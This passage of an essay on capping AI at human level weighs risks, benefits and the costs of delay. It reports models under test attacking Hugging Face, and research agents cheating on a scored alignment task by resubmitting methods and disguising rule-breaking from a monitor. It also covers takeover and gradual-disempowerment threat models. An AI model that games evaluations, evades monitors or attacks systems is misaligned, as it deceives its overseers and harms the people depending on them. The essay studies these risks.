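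Critch and Tsimerman imagine an extreme case of this, in which machines become most of the world's producers, consumers and voters. Covering farmland with solar panels then pays better than growing food, and people starve although nobody set out to harm them. The scenario depends on countries giving machines the vote, which they could refuse to do.

Voters can object at any stage, and people who own shares in AI companies would keep an income without working. But most people own few shares, and votes count for less when those in power no longer depend on the voters. It is hard to say how likely people are to lose their influence, because that depends on political choices over decades. A lasting human-level stage would give people more time to notice the problem, but also more time for their influence to decline.

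### The view that AI is a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think ordinary institutions can handle harms like these. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they compare AI with electricity and the internet, which transformed society over decades. They argue that a sudden advance in AI methods doesn't bring sudden change, because companies take time to build products with the new methods and people take time to start using those products.

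Factories gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years, until their owners redesigned whole production lines around it. Safety concerns slow adoption further. A hospital tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, had seemed accurate in testing but missed two thirds of cases in use. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to stay in control of AI, and more and more jobs to consist of supervising it. They want policy to focus on resilience, meaning a society's ability to withstand failures and recover. They argue that drastic measures against superintelligence would make things worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology.

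Several results since then support them. The biology trial found that help from AI models with high test scores did not turn beginners into competent virologists, and gains in coding have mostly not led to gains in finished software. An alert maintainer stopped the worst attack in AISI's tests. The 2026 Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues) says that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and it now treats societal resilience as a research priority of its own. Investigations into November's computer failures at airlines and banks, which some people blamed on AI, pointed to a router installation, a software bug and a network-capacity problem, according to IBTimes UK.

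The incidents of 2026 are also the best evidence against the view. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that risks come mainly from deploying AI rather than developing it, so the speed of progress in methods matters little. But the attacks on Hugging Face and others came from models under test, some of them unreleased, and slow adoption by hospitals or factories didn't prevent them. Companies also took weeks or months to notice some incidents. In cybersecurity, attackers can use AI against victims who haven't adopted it, and the length of task a model can complete has been doubling within months.

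The view is therefore more convincing for jobs and laboratory work than for attacks on software. It also doesn't settle how the economic transformation it predicts would turn out. A change that takes decades gives institutions time to adapt, but gradual disempowerment could happen over the same period.

### How the three routes affect each risk

The table assumes that each route works as intended. Its imitation column describes models without the further reinforcement learning that today's products receive. Such a model would probably be less persistent than the agents of 2026, and Cohen and Hutter argue that it would be unlikely to cause extinction. But it could still imitate a criminal or an obedient official.

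| Risk and what it needs | Imitation only | Deliberate cap at human level | Narrow systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks: expert programming and some autonomy | Reduces | Leaves mostly untouched unless it also covers hacking skill | Removes, except in programming and security tools |
| Biological weapons: expert knowledge of one subject and a skilled person | Leaves mostly untouched | Reduces only if developers also remove the subject | Removes, except in biology tools |
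| Unauthorised actions: persistence and freedom to act | Reduces | Reduces if it also limits autonomy | Reduces |
| Lasting takeover: many copies, strategy and control of hardware | Reduces | Reduces, especially with a limit on copies | Nearly removes, unless somebody combines the systems |
| Concentration of power: many competent, obedient workers | Leaves untouched | Reduces the gap between rivals but may favour licence holders | Reduces, but surveillance and weapons remain |
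| Displacement of workers: adequate work at a lower cost | Leaves mostly untouched | Leaves mostly untouched | Slows |
| Gradual loss of influence: broad competence and people willing to delegate | Leaves untouched | Leaves mostly untouched, but gives more time to respond | Reduces |

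## Benefits kept and benefits given up

If AI stopped at human level, people would still get many of its benefits. Others would come later than with superintelligence, and some might never come.

### Which benefits need superintelligence

Many of the benefits people hope to get from AI need only a large supply of competent workers. Every child could have a private tutor, and every small business could have a good bookkeeper. Tutors and bookkeepers already know how to do this work, but there are too few of them and they cost too much. Human-level AI would be enough if it were cheap and reliable.

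Other benefits depend on great skill in one field, which narrow systems such as AlphaFold can supply. A note from Forethought suggests that governments restrict AI that can automate AI research but encourage systems that help people make decisions, for example by forecasting events or finding treaties that benefit both sides. The hope is that these systems become superhuman at such tasks before more general systems arrive. This may be hard, because forecasting world events draws on knowledge of almost everything, so a superhuman forecaster might not be narrow.

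It is much less clear which benefits require general ability beyond the human level. Geoffrey Irving told Reed that superintelligence, if it did what people intended, could solve ageing and make software without bugs, perhaps within years or decades. Nobody knows whether such problems need greater intelligence or just far more research. Suppose human-level systems would take 40 years to cure a disease and a superintelligence would take five. If AI stayed at human level, people would still get the cure, but 35 years later.

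### Cognitive industrialization

Work that AI can already do would keep getting cheaper even if the best models stopped improving. Genewein and colleagues call this cognitive industrialization. Much cognitive work would become a commodity like electricity or steel, and customers could buy it from any of several suppliers.

The estimate of a fourfold yearly fall in cost combines a threefold gain from algorithms with a 1.5-fold gain from hardware, rounded down from 4.5. A task that costs $C_0$ today would then cost $C_0/4^t$ after $t$ years.

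The table applies this to a task that costs $1 billion today, and shows what happens if one of the trends stops.

| Years from now | Both trends continue | Only algorithms improve | Only hardware improves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | $244,000 | $1.4 million | $88 million |
| 10 | $954 | $17,000 | $17 million |

If both trends continued for ten years, a school or a patients' group could afford work that only the largest companies can pay for now. Genewein and colleagues' examples include generating and comparing ideas for new uses of existing drugs, and translating 500,000 lines of code into another programming language in under two weeks. Finding weaknesses in other people's software would become just as cheap.

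The rate may be an underestimate. Prices for a fixed level of performance have recently fallen 5- to 13-fold a year, though competition between suppliers explains part of this. But some ways of enforcing a limit would also stop some of the savings. The halt that MIRI researchers propose bans research into better algorithms, which would leave only the gains from hardware, while a ban on new chips would leave only those from algorithms.

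Cheaper computation also matters less if most valuable work needs larger models, or if people are competing with each other. For example, companies might have to spend more on AI every year to defend their networks, because attackers could afford more AI too. Computation is also only part of the cost. If an engineer has to spend $10,000 worth of time checking the result, the job will cost at least $10,000 even if the computation is free.

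### What AI has added so far

Software development shows how much the human part of a job can matter. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and compared those who adopted AI tools with similar developers who had not. Tools that complete lines of code raised coding activity by 40 percent, interactive agents brought the total gain to 140 percent, and autonomous agents brought it to 180 percent.

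The gains shrank as the work got closer to a finished product. Coding rose sharply, while releases rose much less. MIT Sloan reports that the number of projects rose by 50 percent, which is between the two. App stores received more new apps, but total downloads didn't rise.

Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort of 0.25, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. In the formula economists commonly use for this, output is

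$$Y=\left(\tfrac12A^{-3}+\tfrac12H^{-3}\right)^{-1/3}$$

where $A$ is AI effort and $H$ is human effort. The exponents follow from the estimate, but the equal weights are an assumption for illustration. If both start at 1, doubling AI effort raises output by 21 percent, and unlimited AI effort raises it by only 26 percent. To get much more, a company would have to hire more people or let AI take over the human part of the job.

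*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) describes one company's push to double output. AI came to write about 90 percent of proposed code changes, and the number of changes rose to 3.1 times the early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold. The share of changes that at least one person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share that received an automated AI review rose from about 19 to 84 percent. The company kept pace by letting more changes skip human review, so part of the gain may have come from less checking.

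Current AI may still have much more to offer despite these results. Irving believes there is a large "product overhang", meaning that people have barely begun to learn how to use existing models. He thinks the economy would keep gaining from today's models for ten years if all new training stopped, although he accepts that stronger models would do more. The app figures suggest one limit on these gains, since people have only so much time to use new software. Demand for medical care or tutoring is probably much further from that limit.

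### Time to study systems that people can still check

A long human-level stage would also give researchers time to make AI safer before it became much more capable than they are. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, expects a "safety windfall" once developers have a system that is ready to become AGI, because researchers can then test the real system and use it to help with their work. He imagines very fast safety progress for weeks or months, fast progress for about another year, and much slower progress after that. If he is right, the first year of such a stage would improve safety far more than the tenth.

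There is some evidence that AI can help with alignment research. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 try to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open-weight models. These included deception, telling users what they want to hear, and revealing private information. Five agents worked on each problem for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed training methods, tested each one for about 30 minutes on a single chip, and shared their results. They were not allowed to copy the behaviour of a stronger model.

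For each safety test, the researchers measured how much of the gap to a perfect score a method closed:

$$\text{closed}=\frac{\text{new score}-\text{old score}}{1-\text{old score}}$$

A model that improved from 40 to 70 percent closed half the gap. The overall score was the geometric mean across three to five tests, which is zero if any test shows no improvement, so an agent couldn't succeed by improving the model on only one test. The researchers also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

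For all ten problems, the agents' top-ranked method also improved the model's score on a test the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. For seven of the problems, 28 safety researchers had each spent up to eight hours developing an idea. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. But the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, while the AI result was the best of about 150 attempts, so Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison.

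A smaller experiment came closer to how a developer might use such agents. Claude Sonnet 5 designed training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had already received some safety training. After about 60 hours, the best version scored 65 percent on an automated audit of the ten behaviours, while the released model, which had gone through Anthropic's full process, scored 72 percent. The audit did not cover other kinds of bad behaviour, and the researchers did not test whether improvements like these last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

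The monitoring system found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 percent. In most of these, an agent resubmitted the same method to try to get a higher score by chance, but some agents tried to disguise methods that broke the rules. None of this affected the reported results. Chen and colleagues note that their agents weren't trying very hard to avoid detection, and that other agents might try harder.

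All of this work had a score to improve, which much of alignment research lacks. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), which Irving co-wrote, argues that automated research could fail even if the agents aren't sabotaging it. When answers are hard for people to judge, researchers and agents might overlook the same systematic errors and wrongly conclude that the next system is safe. That would be worse than finding no solution, because developers would go ahead with that system.

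Lessons from human-level systems may also not apply to stronger ones. Irving expects a "phase shift" when models surpass the people supervising them, and all the present evidence comes from before that shift. He gives an example from Sparrow, a DeepMind chatbot from around 2022. Developers trained it to answer factual questions without saying racist things. When they trained it to write poetry as well, it still answered questions politely but readily wrote racist poems.

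A human-level stage could still be useful despite this objection, since researchers could find many failures and develop methods for fixing them. But no amount of time at human level would directly test what happens beyond it. The lessons would be most useful if developers then increased capability in small steps and checked at each one whether the methods still worked.

### The cost of waiting

If superintelligence is delayed, people will keep dying of things that it might cure. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that would otherwise be fatal.

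His simplest model considers only people alive now. They have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400. Suppose the alternative is never to build it, and that building it immediately has a probability $x$ of killing everyone. Building it raises average life expectancy if

$$(1-x)\times1400>40$$

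which is true for any $x$ below about 97 percent. This is a result about averages, and few people would accept such a gamble with their own lives.

Waiting for safer methods is usually a better option than either of these. Let $p_0$ be the risk of catastrophe at the start and $r$ the rate at which safety work reduces it. Let $m_0$ and $m_1$ be the yearly death rates before and after superintelligence, here 1/40 and 1/1,400. Bostrom shows that the best time to wait is

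$$t^*=\frac1r\ln\left(\frac{p_0(m_0+r)}{m_0-m_1}\right)$$

or zero if the formula gives a negative number. The table shows what it gives for several starting risks and rates of progress.

| Risk at the start | Risk falls 1% a year | 10% a year | 50% a year | 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | no wait | no wait | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | no wait | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | no wait | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |

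Waiting achieves little if safety work is very slow, and a short wait is enough if it is very fast. In Bostrom's more detailed models, the best choice is often to reach AGI quickly and then pause for months or a few years before full deployment. So even his case against long delays supports a short stop near human level.

The model probably overestimates the harm of a short delay. Its death rate of 1 in 40 a year would mean about 200 million deaths annually. The real number is less than a third of that because most people alive today are not close to death. With the actual rate of about 0.75 percent, the eight-month wait in the table becomes about 11 years. The true wait would be somewhat shorter, since the death rate among people now alive rises as they age.

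### How much safety a year of delay has to buy

Carlsmith considers a year of delay worthwhile if it lowers AI risk by 0.1 to 1 percentage point, depending on which of two background risks it is weighed against. The first is the risk of death for people now alive. If about 60 million of 8 billion people die each year and superintelligence would have saved them all, a year's delay must lower the risk of an AI catastrophe by more than 0.75 percentage points to be worthwhile. The second is the risk to humanity's long-term survival from other threats, such as engineered pandemics, which he puts at 0.1 percent a year.

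The result depends on whose interests count and on what human-level AI does to the world in the meantime. The table varies these assumptions.

| What counts, and under which assumptions | Cost of a year's delay | Fall in AI risk needed |
|---|---|---|
| People now alive, if superintelligence would prevent all deaths | 60 million lives | 0.75 points |
| People now alive, if human-level AI already prevents half of those deaths | 30 million lives | 0.375 points |
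| Humanity's survival, with a 0.1% yearly risk from other threats | 0.1% chance of losing the future | 0.1 points |
| Humanity's survival, if human-level AI raises that risk to 1% | 1% chance of losing the future | 1 point |
| Total wellbeing over a billion years, with no other threats | one year in a billion | 0.0000001 points |

The last row follows the reasoning of Bostrom (2003), who argued that if all possible future lives count equally, lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than 10 million years. His 2026 paper reaches a very different conclusion mainly because it leaves out future generations, as he says openly. In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Haggstrom criticises that choice. He also objects that the paper ignores whether people agree to the risk, and thinks developers should have the consent of a solid majority of the world's population.

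People who expect to benefit personally may also accept more danger than humanity should. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* finds that a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, but that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept even more. Bostrom points out that the old and the sick have more to gain from an early launch than the young and healthy, who can more easily wait.

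Under most of these assumptions, a few years of delay seem worthwhile if the risk starts at several percent or more and safety research is making good progress. A delay of decades would be worthwhile only if research were making slow but steady progress on a large risk, or if we gave great weight to future generations.

Medical progress made with human-level AI could greatly reduce the number of people who die during a long wait for superintelligence. Bostrom gives the example of a treatment, expected within five years, that cuts deaths from ageing by 90 percent. About as many people would then die during a 50-year wait as would die in nine and a half years without the treatment. He doubts that such gains would come quickly, because new treatments need long clinical trials. He thinks near-human-level AI is more likely to raise death rates at first, through new weapons or war.
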